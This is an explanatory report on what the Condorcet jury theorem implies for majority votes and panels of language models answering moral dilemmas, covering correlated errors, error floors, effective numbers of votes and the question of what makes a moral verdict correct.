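# Majority votes of language models on moral questions: what the Condorcet jury theorem does and does not support

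## The jury theorem and how it is applied to language models

The Condorcet jury theorem is a result in probability theory about how often a majority vote is right. The Marquis de Condorcet published it in 1785 with juries and assemblies in mind. Researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and different models can disagree, so a vote is a simple way to get one answer from many. Voting works well on arithmetic problems. Moral questions are harder, partly because people disagree about what would count as a right answer.

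Suppose a man loses his job and hides it from his mother, who is paying part of his rent out of her savings. His sister finds out and tells the mother. Someone asks a model 25 times, each time in a fresh conversation, whether the sister's action was acceptable, and it answers "acceptable" 17 times and "unacceptable" 8 times. The same person then asks five different models once each, and three answer "acceptable". The first count is decent evidence that the model leans towards "acceptable" on this wording of the case. The second shows that the five models are close to evenly divided. Neither count is evidence of whether the sister acted acceptably unless there is reason to think that a vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Condorcet's theorem is the standard account of what follows when that condition holds.

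In this report, a verdict is a model's final answer. For example, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) instructs a model to call the main actor's behaviour ACCEPTABLE or UNACCEPTABLE and then give a short rationale. A sample is one answer from a model whose output varies from run to run, and a panel is a set of different models that each vote on the same question. A majority is more than half of the votes, while a plurality is the largest share, whatever its size. The difference matters only when there are three or more options.

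### The theorem

Readers largely forgot Condorcet's result after his death. Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958, and Bernard Grofman seems to have coined the name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" in 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. In its modern form, the theorem concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Each voter has the same probability $p$ of picking the correct option, called the voter's competence, and $p$ is above one half. The voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger group than in a smaller one (with odd group sizes to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) also lists the condition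 that every voter chooses exactly one option, so a model that replies "it depends" has not cast a vote in Condorcet's sense.

For $n$ voters, with $n$ odd, the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. With three voters and $p = 0.6$, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. The same calculation for larger groups gives these values:

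| Competence of each voter | 1 voter | 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.6$ | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| $p = 0.51$ | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| $p = 0.4$ | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The jury theorem relies on the law of large numbers. Independent voters who each have the same probability $p$ of being correct behave like tosses of one biased coin, so over many votes the share of correct ones settles near $p$. If $p$ is 0.6, about 60% of the votes are correct, and so the majority is too.

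A second argument, which Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, set out in full, shows why the climb never reverses. Add two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the group was one vote away from the other outcome. Either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers are right, or it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Writing $n = 2m+1$, the net gain is

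$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\, [p(1-p)]^{m+1} (2p-1).$$

The last factor in this expression has the sign of $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the others are positive. At $p = 0.6$, going from one voter to three raises the probability that the majority is right by 0.048, and going from three to five raises it by another 0.035. At $p = 0.4$, the same changes lower it by the same amounts. Every extra pair of voters then makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 voters is right about one time in fifty.

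The sister's case shows how much the conclusion depends on $p$. Suppose that both verdicts were equally likely to be correct beforehand and that the 25 votes came from independent voters with $p = 0.6$. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and opposing votes cancel. A 17–8 count has a margin of nine, which puts the probability that "acceptable" is correct at about 0.97. The panel's 3–2 count has a margin of one, so its majority verdict has a 0.6 probability of being correct, the same as after a single vote. If $p$ were 0.4 instead, the 17–8 count would put the probability for "acceptable" at about 0.03.

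The split alone does not show which of these situations holds. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that voters with competence $p$ and voters with competence $1-p$ divide in any given proportion equally often. They also show that disagreement is not a sign of failure. With 20 independent voters who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be correct, yet in about 61 percent of votes there are at least two voters on each side.

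### Why one model gives many answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and higher settings give less likely tokens a greater chance. One different word early on can change the reasoning that follows, and the verdict may change with it.

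*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found that answers to moral questionnaires quickly became less stable as the temperature rose. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) used a published insider-trading test, with 300 samples at each temperature. A single model's violation rate differed by up to 48 percentage points between temperatures, compared with 3 to 10 points between repeated runs at the same temperature. A model's majority verdict may therefore change with the temperature at which it is sampled.

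Models answer everyday dilemmas more consistently than these figures suggest. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When asked again at a temperature of 0.4, the models changed their verdicts in 4 to 13 percent of cases. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), two Claude models gave the same answer to identical moral prompts 97.5 and 98.8 percent of the time, and a third model did so 85.6 percent of the time. Answers vary more on finer scales. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) presented healthcare vignettes to 19 model configurations ten times each, with five or seven possible answers, and the most common answer had a median share of 63 to 84 percent, depending on the question.

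This limits what repeated sampling can do. If a model gives the same verdict 98 times in 100, a majority vote over 25 samples will nearly always give the same verdict as a single sample.

### Self-consistency and panels

Self-consistency means sampling one model several times and keeping its most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, drew 40 outputs at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and counted only the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B model got 56.5 percent correct when it always took the most probable token and 74.4 percent with the vote.

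Their explanation was that different lines of sound reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. If so, the right answer can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right only 30 percent of the time, where the correct answer still wins the vote because the wrong answers are all different. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that the probability of the correct option winning a plurality approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, if the voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one.

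When the only verdicts are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", wrong samples all give the same answer instead of splitting among several. A model that is right 30 percent of the time on such a question will have a correct majority over 25 samples less than 2 percent of the time. Accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples only on questions where the correct answer is the model's most likely one, although the textbook lists this rise as a property of self-consistency without that condition. One of the yes-or-no tasks Wang and colleagues used was to say whether a coin is still heads up after a few flips. Their smallest model, UL2-20B, scored 50.4 percent on it without voting and 50.5 percent with 40 votes, which is about what the theorem predicts for voters who are right half the time.

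A panel instead gets its variety from the differences between models. So far, panels have mainly been used to grade other models' work. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of several smaller models from different families in place of one large judge. Across six datasets, the panel did better than the single judge, showed less of the bias that comes with relying on one model, and cost less than a seventh as much.

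Researchers often use juries of models because there are too many answers for people to score. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) required more than 10,000 scores, too many for its medical experts, so it used a jury of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The jury averaged its scores instead of voting. Its scores agreed well with the experts' overall but were consistently stricter. Averaging does not remove strictness that all three models share, but the researchers could correct for it because they had 300 expert scores to calibrate against.

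There are two further reasons to take majority votes on moral questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that people increasingly bring everyday moral and interpersonal problems to language models, and advice is poor if a second try would have produced a different answer. Developers also need labelled examples to train models on, and majority verdicts are easy to obtain as labels, although any errors in them pass to the model trained on them.

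### An early test on language models

Machine-learning researchers have treated groups of neural networks as voters since 1990 (*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, 2026). Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues ran an early explicit test of the theorem on language models in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (2024). They asked models to label about 65,000 headlines from Bloomberg's daily market summaries as positive, negative or indecisive, and scored the labels by how markets moved the next day. Three models they had trained further on such headlines, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa, performed almost equally well. Their F-scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.49 and 0.51, where random guessing gives 0.33.

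Voting hardly helped. Compared with GPT-3.5 alone, the three-model vote left the F-score unchanged to two decimal places, and a vote that also included the untrained versions changed it by 0.01. Recall, the share of each label's headlines that a model finds, fell by 0.01 with both votes. For comparison, if three independent voters each labeled 52 percent of headlines correctly and their errors were split evenly between the other two labels, they would label about 59 percent correctly by voting.

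Because the theorem's other conditions seemed to hold, Lefort and colleagues concluded that the models were not independent. That is probably right, but they go too far when they add that without independence a majority should not beat its best member. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a gain but not necessary, and partly correlated voters often produce a small one. The test also cannot show whether the models make the same errors because they are similar or because some headlines would mislead any sensible reader, as when good news precedes a fall in the market.

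### Competence and independence

Sasahara and colleagues explain that one model's repeated answers to the same question, under a fixed prompt and fixed settings, are independent draws with a constant $p$, so the binomial formula holds exactly. Whether voting helps then depends on the model's competence, meaning its $p$ on the question at hand. A model could be right 80 percent of the time over 100 dilemmas because its $p$ is 0.95 on 80 of them and 0.2 on the other 20. With enough samples, the majority will be right on all of the 80 and wrong on all of the 20. Voting therefore leaves accuracy at 80 percent but makes the wrong verdicts look settled.

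Competence on a moral question also presupposes that one of the verdicts is correct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call correctness "undefined" in normative judgment. Sasahara and colleagues restrict their analysis to questions with a ground truth, and give the fairness of a policy as a typical example of a question without one. If they are right, $p$ has no value for such questions.

Independence is the harder condition to meet for a panel, or for any vote among systems with a common origin. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a vote by three classifiers of speakers in city council meetings, all running the same underlying model with different examples and context. Individually they were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time, and their majority was right 87.7 percent of the time. The paper acknowledges that independence fails and calls the result consistent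 with Condorcet "under weak positive correlation", but "weak" understates the correlation. The majority was one point more accurate than the best classifier, whereas a majority of three independent voters with the same accuracies would have been right 94.3 percent of the time, a gain of 7.6 points.

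## Theory: how shared causes limit a majority

The three council-meeting classifiers voted separately but tended to be wrong about the same speakers. Jury theorists generally explain such shared errors by causes that influence several voters at once, and most corrections to Condorcet's theorem start from this explanation.

### Correlation without communication

A secret ballot keeps voters from influencing one another, but it does not make their votes independent in the theorem's sense, because the same things can mislead voters who never talk.

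In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to confer. The advisers all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will get the answer wrong together. The same would happen if they all relied on a mistaken theory to interpret the figures, or even if bad weather gave them all a headache.

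A common cause is a factor that influences two or more votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared influences on how people see a question (language, concepts, methods), and shared circumstances that have nothing to do with the question but affect how well people judge. The resulting correlation between votes is usually positive. For example, if several advisers rely on the same figures, one adviser's error makes it more likely that the figures are misleading and that the next adviser is wrong too.

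These shared causes also affect language models. The case description is their shared evidence. If it omits that the mother once asked the sister to warn her about any money trouble, all 25 samples and all five panel members judge without that fact. Models share concepts because developers train them on heavily overlapping text with similar methods. The overlap is greater within one family of models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) points out that models in the same family tend to share training data, architectures and ways of failing. The wording of the question is a shared circumstance, so any nudge it gives towards "unacceptable" affects every voter.

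Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that when all voters draw on the same small set of unreliable sources, even a very large electorate is no more reliable than that set. Pivato (2017) reviews this result in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*.

### Independence once the facts are given

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in 1956 that if two things coincide more often than chance would explain, and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is held fixed. Given the advisers' figures, theories and weather, knowing that one adviser erred does not further help predict whether another did. This suggests a weaker premise, that votes are conditionally independent, meaning independent given each value of a variable $x$. Here $x$ stands for "the facts" and can contain as much or as little about the case as the theorist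 likes.

The conditional jury theorem adds a condition on competence. For every value of $x$, all voters must have the same probability of being right, and that probability must be above one half. The conclusions are then the same as Condorcet's.

In the most common form of the theorem, $x$ contains only the correct answer. A juror must then be right more than half the time when the defendant is guilty, and also when the defendant is innocent. This is a stricter condition than being right more than half the time overall. For example, suppose a model answers "unacceptable" 95 percent of the time whatever the case, and 70 of 100 dilemmas involve unacceptable behaviour. The model is right 68 percent of the time overall but only 5 percent of the time on the other 30 dilemmas, so the theorem does not apply to it.

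A more fundamental problem is that the two conditions are hard to justify together. Conditional independence is plausible only if $x$ includes nearly all the common causes, whereas competence above one half for every value of $x$ is plausible only if $x$ includes very little. For example, a judge may be right in most trials but wrong more often than not in trials where a lying witness seems honest. If $x$ is detailed enough to identify such trials, the competence condition fails, and if $x$ leaves out the witness, the judges' errors are correlated again. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, considers several notions of probability and finds none under which both premises are justified. The premises don't logically contradict each other, however, and both would hold in a world without misleading cases.

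Repeated sampling of a single model illustrates the dilemma. The samples are independent because fixing the model, prompt and settings also fixes all their common causes. The competence condition would then require the model to answer every question correctly more than half the time, which is implausible.

The encyclopedia allows a possible exception to this limit if every voter brings new evidence, for example if many doctors each run their own test on a patient. Even then, something unusual about the patient could make all the tests misleading. Sampling a model again is not like running a new test, because the description and the model's training are the same each time.

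### Misleading cases and the limit of a majority

If every voter were right 51 percent of the time and the votes were independent, a majority of 100,000 would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions. Dietrich and Spiekermann take this as a reason to doubt the premises, since no real electorate is that reliable. Their alternative keeps the assumption that votes are independent conditional on $x$, which contains all the common causes, but weakens the assumption about competence.

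Some assumption about voters' competence is still needed, because a good average is not enough to make a large majority reliable. In one of their examples, half of all problems are easy, and each voter has a 0.99 probability of being right on them. The other half are difficult, and the probability is 0.49. A single voter is therefore right 74 percent of the time. A very large group is right on almost every easy problem and wrong on almost every difficult one, so its majority is right only 50 percent of the time, less often than a single voter.

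Write $p_x$ for a voter's competence on a case with facts $x$. The new condition is that $p_x$ "tends to exceed" one half, meaning that $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ is at least as probable as $\tfrac12-\epsilon$ for every positive $\epsilon$. Competence of 0.55 must be at least as common as 0.45, and 0.8 at least as common as 0.2. All voters must again have the same competence on any given case. Under these premises the majority still becomes more reliable as the group grows, but the probability that it is right approaches

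$$\Pr\left(p_x > \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 \Pr\left(p_x = \tfrac12\right),$$

which is the probability that the facts favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral. The encyclopedia calls this the competence-sensitive jury theorem. If 80 percent of the advisers' problems are easy and 20 percent are difficult, adding advisers brings the majority towards 80 percent and no further.

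The limit follows from applying the law of large numbers to each kind of case separately. Symmetry explains why the steady rise needs the condition on competence. A majority is right on cases with competence 0.6 exactly as often as it is wrong on cases with competence 0.4. If the two kinds are equally common, the majority's average accuracy across them is 50 percent at every group size. If there are more 0.6 cases, the surplus raises accuracy as the group grows.

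Two constructed sets of 100 dilemmas show that majority voting can give different results even when single votes are about equally accurate. In the 70/30 set, a model has competence 0.8 on 70 dilemmas and 0.3 on the other 30. In the 45/55 set, it has competence 0.9 on 45 dilemmas and 0.45 on the other 55. A single vote is right about 65 percent of the time in both sets.

| Votes per dilemma | 1 | 3 | 9 | 25 | 101 | Unlimited |
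|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 set | 65.0% | 69.2% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 70.0% | 70% |
| 45/55 set | 65.3% | 67.1% | 65.8% | 61.8% | 53.6% | 45% |

In the 70/30 set, unlimited voting raises total accuracy by five points because accuracy on the easy dilemmas rises to 100 percent, which outweighs the loss on the hard ones. Accuracy on the 30 hard dilemmas falls from 30 percent with one vote to 10 percent with nine and eventually to zero, a decline that the total alone does not show. In the 45/55 set, unlimited voting lowers total accuracy by twenty points, even though a single vote on the hard dilemmas is only slightly less accurate than a coin flip.

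Average majority accuracy on both sets is highest with a small number of votes. Neither set meets the "tends to exceed" condition, because there are no dilemmas with competence 0.7 to offset those with 0.3, and none with 0.55 to offset those with 0.45. Each extra pair of votes has roughly $4p(1-p)$ times the effect of the previous pair, which is 0.64 at competence 0.8, 0.84 at 0.3 and 0.99 at 0.45. Accuracy on the easy dilemmas therefore rises quickly and levels off after a handful of votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos found the same pattern using simulations and mathematical analysis. They report that accuracy, averaged over a realistic range of task difficulty, is often highest for groups of moderate size. The Santa Fe Institute's account of the study gives the example of expert panels,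 which face mostly easy questions and some hard ones.

The margin of the vote helps somewhat in the 45/55 set. With many samples, the easy dilemmas split about 90 to 10 for the right answer and the hard ones about 55 to 45 for the wrong one, so a cautious user could set the close votes aside. The margin is much less helpful in the 70/30 set, where correct majorities are about 80 to 20 and mistaken ones about 70 to 30.

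Improving the model on the hard dilemmas can raise accuracy far more than adding votes. If competence on the 55 hard dilemmas rose from 0.45 to 0.51, the accuracy of a single vote would rise from 65 percent to 69 percent, and that of a majority of unlimited votes would rise from 45 percent to 100 percent, though getting close to 100 would take many thousands of votes per dilemma. Dietrich and Spiekermann draw a similar lesson for democracies. They think the theorem restores the importance of education and of discussion before the vote.

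The members of a panel differ in competence on the same case, so the theorem does not apply to them as it stands. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved in 1989 that as a panel of independent voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if average competence is above one half and 0 if it is below. Adding members therefore drives accuracy towards zero on any kind of dilemma that they get wrong more often than not. A small panel can still be right more than half the time when its average competence is below one half. For example, three voters with competence 0.8 and two who are always wrong have an average of 0.48, but their majority is right 51.2 percent of the time, because it is right exactly when all three good voters are.

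### The error floor when difficulty varies smoothly

Real dilemmas do not come in just two grades of difficulty. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, and Turkmen and colleagues use a model in which difficulty varies continuously. On each case, voter $i$ has a hidden score

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i .$$

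Here $W$ is a random draw shared by all voters on that case, and $\varepsilon_i$ is voter $i$'s own draw. All the draws are independent and come from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. A high $W$ means the case is misleading. Voter $i$ is right if $Z_i \le \Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$, so its overall probability of being right is $p$. The parameter $\rho$ is the latent correlation, the correlation between two voters' hidden scores. The voters are independent at $\rho = 0$ and are all right or all wrong together at $\rho = 1$.

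To find out what an unlimited majority can achieve, fix the shared draw at $W = w$. The votes are then independent, and each is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,w}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

This is above one half exactly when the numerator is positive, so when $w$ is below $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho}$. An unlimited majority is right on all of those cases and wrong on all the others. For $p$ above one half, its error rate is therefore

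$$\Pr\left(W > \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

| Competence $p$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 29% | 34% | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 9% | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 5% |

The last column shows the error rate of a single voter. Li and Hai's estimates of the latent correlation between models from different families average about 0.6. At that correlation, even an infinite panel of voters with competence 0.8 eliminates less than a third of the errors a single voter would make. Weak voters gain least from voting, which reduces the error rate only from 40 to 37 percent at competence 0.6 but eliminates two thirds of errors at competence 0.95.

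Turkmen and colleagues prove that when the two answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand, no rule that uses only the votes can get below this floor. Unlimited votes would reveal the exact split, say 80 to 20, but the split is the same whether the case is fair and the 80 are right or the case is misleading and the 80 are wrong. Since $p$ is above one half, the case is more likely to be fair, so the best rule is to choose the majority's answer.

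The floor exists because the model assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve, which has no upper end, so some cases are always misleading enough to push competence below one half. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, whatever the shared causes are, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that they bring competence below one half as the number of voters grows without limit (leaving aside cases where competence is exactly one half). If they never do, the majority still approaches certainty, however correlated the voters are. For example, if competence is 0.9 on half the cases and 0.6 on the rest, the voters' errors are correlated because they cluster on the harder half, but the majority's error rate still approaches zero.

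Whether the bell curve fits is therefore an empirical question. Turkmen and colleagues fitted a version with a separate latent correlation for each pair of models, using 12 models' answers to a medical question set. It reproduced well how often a given number of the models were wrong at once. But those questions had an answer key, and difficulty could be distributed quite differently across moral dilemmas, for instance if models make few errors on most of them but share a firm mistaken view about one type.

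### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise correlation by asking how many independent voters a group is worth. Suppose $k$ voters each have competence $p$, and every pair has error correlation $\phi$, the ordinary correlation between their right-or-wrong records. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the variance of the number of correct votes as $kp(1-p)[1+(k-1)\phi]$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the share of correct votes. Among $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent voters, that share would have variance $p(1-p)/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

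$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

This is Kish's formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked on surveys that sample people in clusters. As $k$ grows, the effective number of votes approaches a ceiling of $1/\phi$. At $\phi = 0.2$, nine voters are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones and a hundred to about 4.8, with a ceiling of 5. At $\phi = 0.5$, nine voters are equivalent to 1.8, with a ceiling of 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine judges has about 2.2 effective votes.

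The effective number is easy to overinterpret because the formula matches the spread of the vote share, not the accuracy of the majority. *Odds Law* makes this qualification about its own version of the ceiling. When errors cluster on hard cases, $\phi$ equals the variance of competence across cases divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is average competence. For the constructed dilemmas, this gives 0.23 for the 70/30 set and 0.22 for the 45/55 set, so the ceilings are 4.3 and 4.5 votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* also offers an approximation that converts the effective number into the accuracy of a majority. It predicts about 75 percent for an unlimited vote on either set, but the true figures are 70 and 45 percent. For the cases with competence 0.9 and 0.6, $\phi$ is 0.12 and the approximation gives 95 percent, but the majority is right every time.

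Individual accuracy and pairwise correlation therefore do not determine how likely a majority is to be correct. Kaniovski (2008) shows this more generally by computing the highest and lowest probability of a correct majority for a jury with given competence and correlation. He also finds a family of cases in which correlation does not affect the jury's accuracy. In another of his models, enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less reliable up to a certain size and more reliable after that.

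The latent correlation $\rho$ differs from $\phi$. It is the correlation between hidden scores that a statistical model assumes behind the votes, while $\phi$ comes directly from the record of right and wrong answers. One can convert between them by using $\rho$ to work out how often two voters are wrong together. With competence 0.8 and $\rho = 0.6$, both are wrong in 9.9 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent if they were independent, which makes $\phi$ 0.37. With competence 0.95, the same $\rho$ gives a $\phi$ of only 0.27. Using 0.37 in the error-floor formula, which takes $\rho$, would give a floor of 8 percent instead of 14, and using 0.6 in Kish's formula, which takes $\phi$, would give a ceiling of 1.7 votes instead of 2.7.

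Theorists also measure dependence in other ways. In a 1989 model, it is the probability $c$ that a voter copies an opinion leader instead of voting independently. If everyone has the same competence, $\phi$ between two followers is $c^2$. *Bridging Dependence* derives such translations so that results from one framework can be applied in another. But the same $\phi$ can give different error rates in different frameworks. If competence is 0.8 and followers copy the leader 30 percent of the time, each follower is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, when the leader is wrong, so the majority of an unlimited number of voters is still right. If they copy half the time, that probability falls to 0.4, and the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, which is 20 percent of the time. The corresponding $\phi$ is 0.25, for which the bell-curve model gives an error rate of about 10 percent. A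 language model whose outputs many developers used as training data could act as an opinion leader.

Two voters can agree often without having correlated errors. Pivato gives the example of two voters who are always right. They agree on everything, but their errors have a covariance of zero. A high rate of agreement between two models is therefore worrying only to the extent that they agree on wrong answers.

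### When wrong answers scatter

With more than two options, the correct one can win a plurality without a majority, as it can in self-consistency on arithmetic, which takes a model's most common answer. Suppose each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong options with probability 0.2. With 101 independent votes, the correct option wins more than 98 percent of the time. If the same voters can only answer yes or no, and are still correct with probability 0.4, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, and the correct one wins about 2 percent of the time.

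The method's success on arithmetic therefore does not carry over directly to moral verdicts, where two different faulty arguments often lead to the same answer. One sample might call the sister's action unacceptable because she broke a confidence, and another because it distressed her mother, but both count as votes for the same answer.

Offering more options helps only if the errors are spread across the wrong ones. If 40 percent of the votes go to the correct option, 45 percent to one tempting wrong option and 15 percent to the rest, the tempting option wins. A shared bias usually produces this kind of pattern. The correct side can also lose because the options split its votes. If an action is in fact acceptable, and 60 percent of votes agree but divide equally between "acceptable" and "admirable", then "unacceptable" wins with 40 percent.

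### When correlation fades as the group grows

Some results keep Condorcet's optimistic conclusion without assuming independence. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority still approaches certainty if the average correlation between voters is small enough, and Pivato extended the result to a large class of voting rules. The reasoning is short. For $n$ voters, the variance of the share of correct votes is

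$$\frac{\sigma}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\kappa,$$

where $\sigma$ is the average variance of a single vote and $\kappa$ is the average covariance between two different voters. The first term vanishes as the group grows. If $\kappa$ vanishes too, the share settles at its expected value. As long as each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, by some fixed margin and whichever answer is correct, that value is above one half and the majority is right.

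Only the average correlation between voters has to approach zero as the electorate grows, so some voters may be very closely correlated. If 1,000 voters live in households of ten, and each household always votes alike but independently of the others, the average correlation between two voters is only about 0.009, and it keeps falling as households join. Pivato proves a similar result for social networks in which only neighbours are correlated. As the population grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population.

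Pivato's review also covers models in which opinions spread by contagion and the correlation between them does not fade. In one model that Sven Berg and Ladha studied, the probability that the majority is right never approaches 1, although a group is still more reliable than one person.

Panels of language models are unlikely to meet the condition. There are only a few model families to choose from, so a panel, unlike the electorate of households, grows mostly by adding members from the same families. Suppose there are four families of equal size, that members of a family always vote alike, and that different families are independent. Each model's errors then coincide with those of a quarter of the panel, so the average error correlation stays close to 0.25. By Kish's formula, the panel is equivalent to four independent votes whether it has 40 members or 400. New families would raise that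 number only if they made different mistakes. If every pair of families had an error correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of families would be equivalent to no more than five independent votes.

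## Philosophical analysis: what makes a moral verdict correct

All the results so far assume that one of the two options is correct, and that it was correct before anyone voted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement process-independence, meaning that the correct answer must not depend on who votes, on their discussion or on how their votes are counted. If a panel's approval made an action acceptable, the panel could never be wrong, and it would make no sense to ask how reliable it is.

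In a criminal trial, the correct verdict depends on a past event. A moral verdict usually depends on both what happened and a moral question. Whether the sister acted acceptably depends partly on whether her brother asked her to keep quiet and whether the mother could afford the rent, and partly on what family members owe one another. Sceptics mostly doubt that the moral question has an answer. Some hold that moral judgments express attitudes, as judgments of taste may do, so a vote has nothing to get right. Others hold that correctness varies from person to person, so "acceptable" could be correct for the sister and incorrect for her brother. Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work, dismissed the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections.

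Defenders of jury theorems reply that the theorems do not require moral realism, the view that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks. Constructivists believe that people make moral facts, for instance through shared agreements or practices. According to the encyclopedia, jury theorems can apply to such facts if people made them before the decision. Suppose a community agreed long ago that one may break a confidence to protect someone's savings. The sister's action is then acceptable in that community, and each of the 25 samples is right or wrong about it.

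In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund requires even less. He uses "moral truth" in a minimal sense: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks that some things are unjust accepts moral truth in this sense. This covers the clear cases but leaves open whether a close call like the sister's has an answer.

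Sometimes the only problem is that the question is ambiguous. "Was it acceptable?" can mean "Did she violate a duty?", "Was it the best thing she could have done?" or "Would a reasonable person blame her?" If the five models on a panel interpret the question differently, their 3–2 vote combines answers to different questions.

A question can have a correct answer that the available evidence does not settle, which philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose the description of the case omits whether the mother had asked to be warned about money trouble, and that she had asked in 80 percent of the families that fit the description. If telling her is acceptable only in those families, the best policy is to answer "acceptable" every time and be wrong about one family in five. No panel, however large, can do better, because the description is the same for both kinds of family. The encyclopedia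 makes an exception for mathematics, where logic determines the answer, although voters may still fail to see it. A moral question that states every relevant fact might be similar. If so, more information would not help, and any errors would come from poor judgment.

### Three possible standards

To call a model's moral verdict correct, a researcher has to compare it with a standard. The standard could be a moral truth independent of opinion, the settled norms of a society, or the majority view of annotators, the people researchers recruit to label cases. These standards can conflict. Suppose a woman reveals her sibling's secret in a society that expects siblings to keep each other's secrets, and most annotators, who live elsewhere, call her action acceptable. The verdict "acceptable" then matches the majority view of the annotators but conflicts with the local norms, and it may or may not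 match the moral truth.

If the standard is moral truth, a model is better than chance when it gives the true verdict on more than half of the cases of a given kind. Nobody has a list of true verdicts to check this against. A researcher could use cases that almost everyone is sure about, such as torturing someone for fun, but a model can get those right and still be wrong about the contested cases that people want a vote on. The split of the votes doesn't help either, since models that are right 70% of the time divide in the same proportions as models that are wrong 70% of the time. Checking for consistency is a partial test. If a model calls one action acceptable and a morally identical one unacceptable, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. Counting such conflicts gives a minimum number of errors but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

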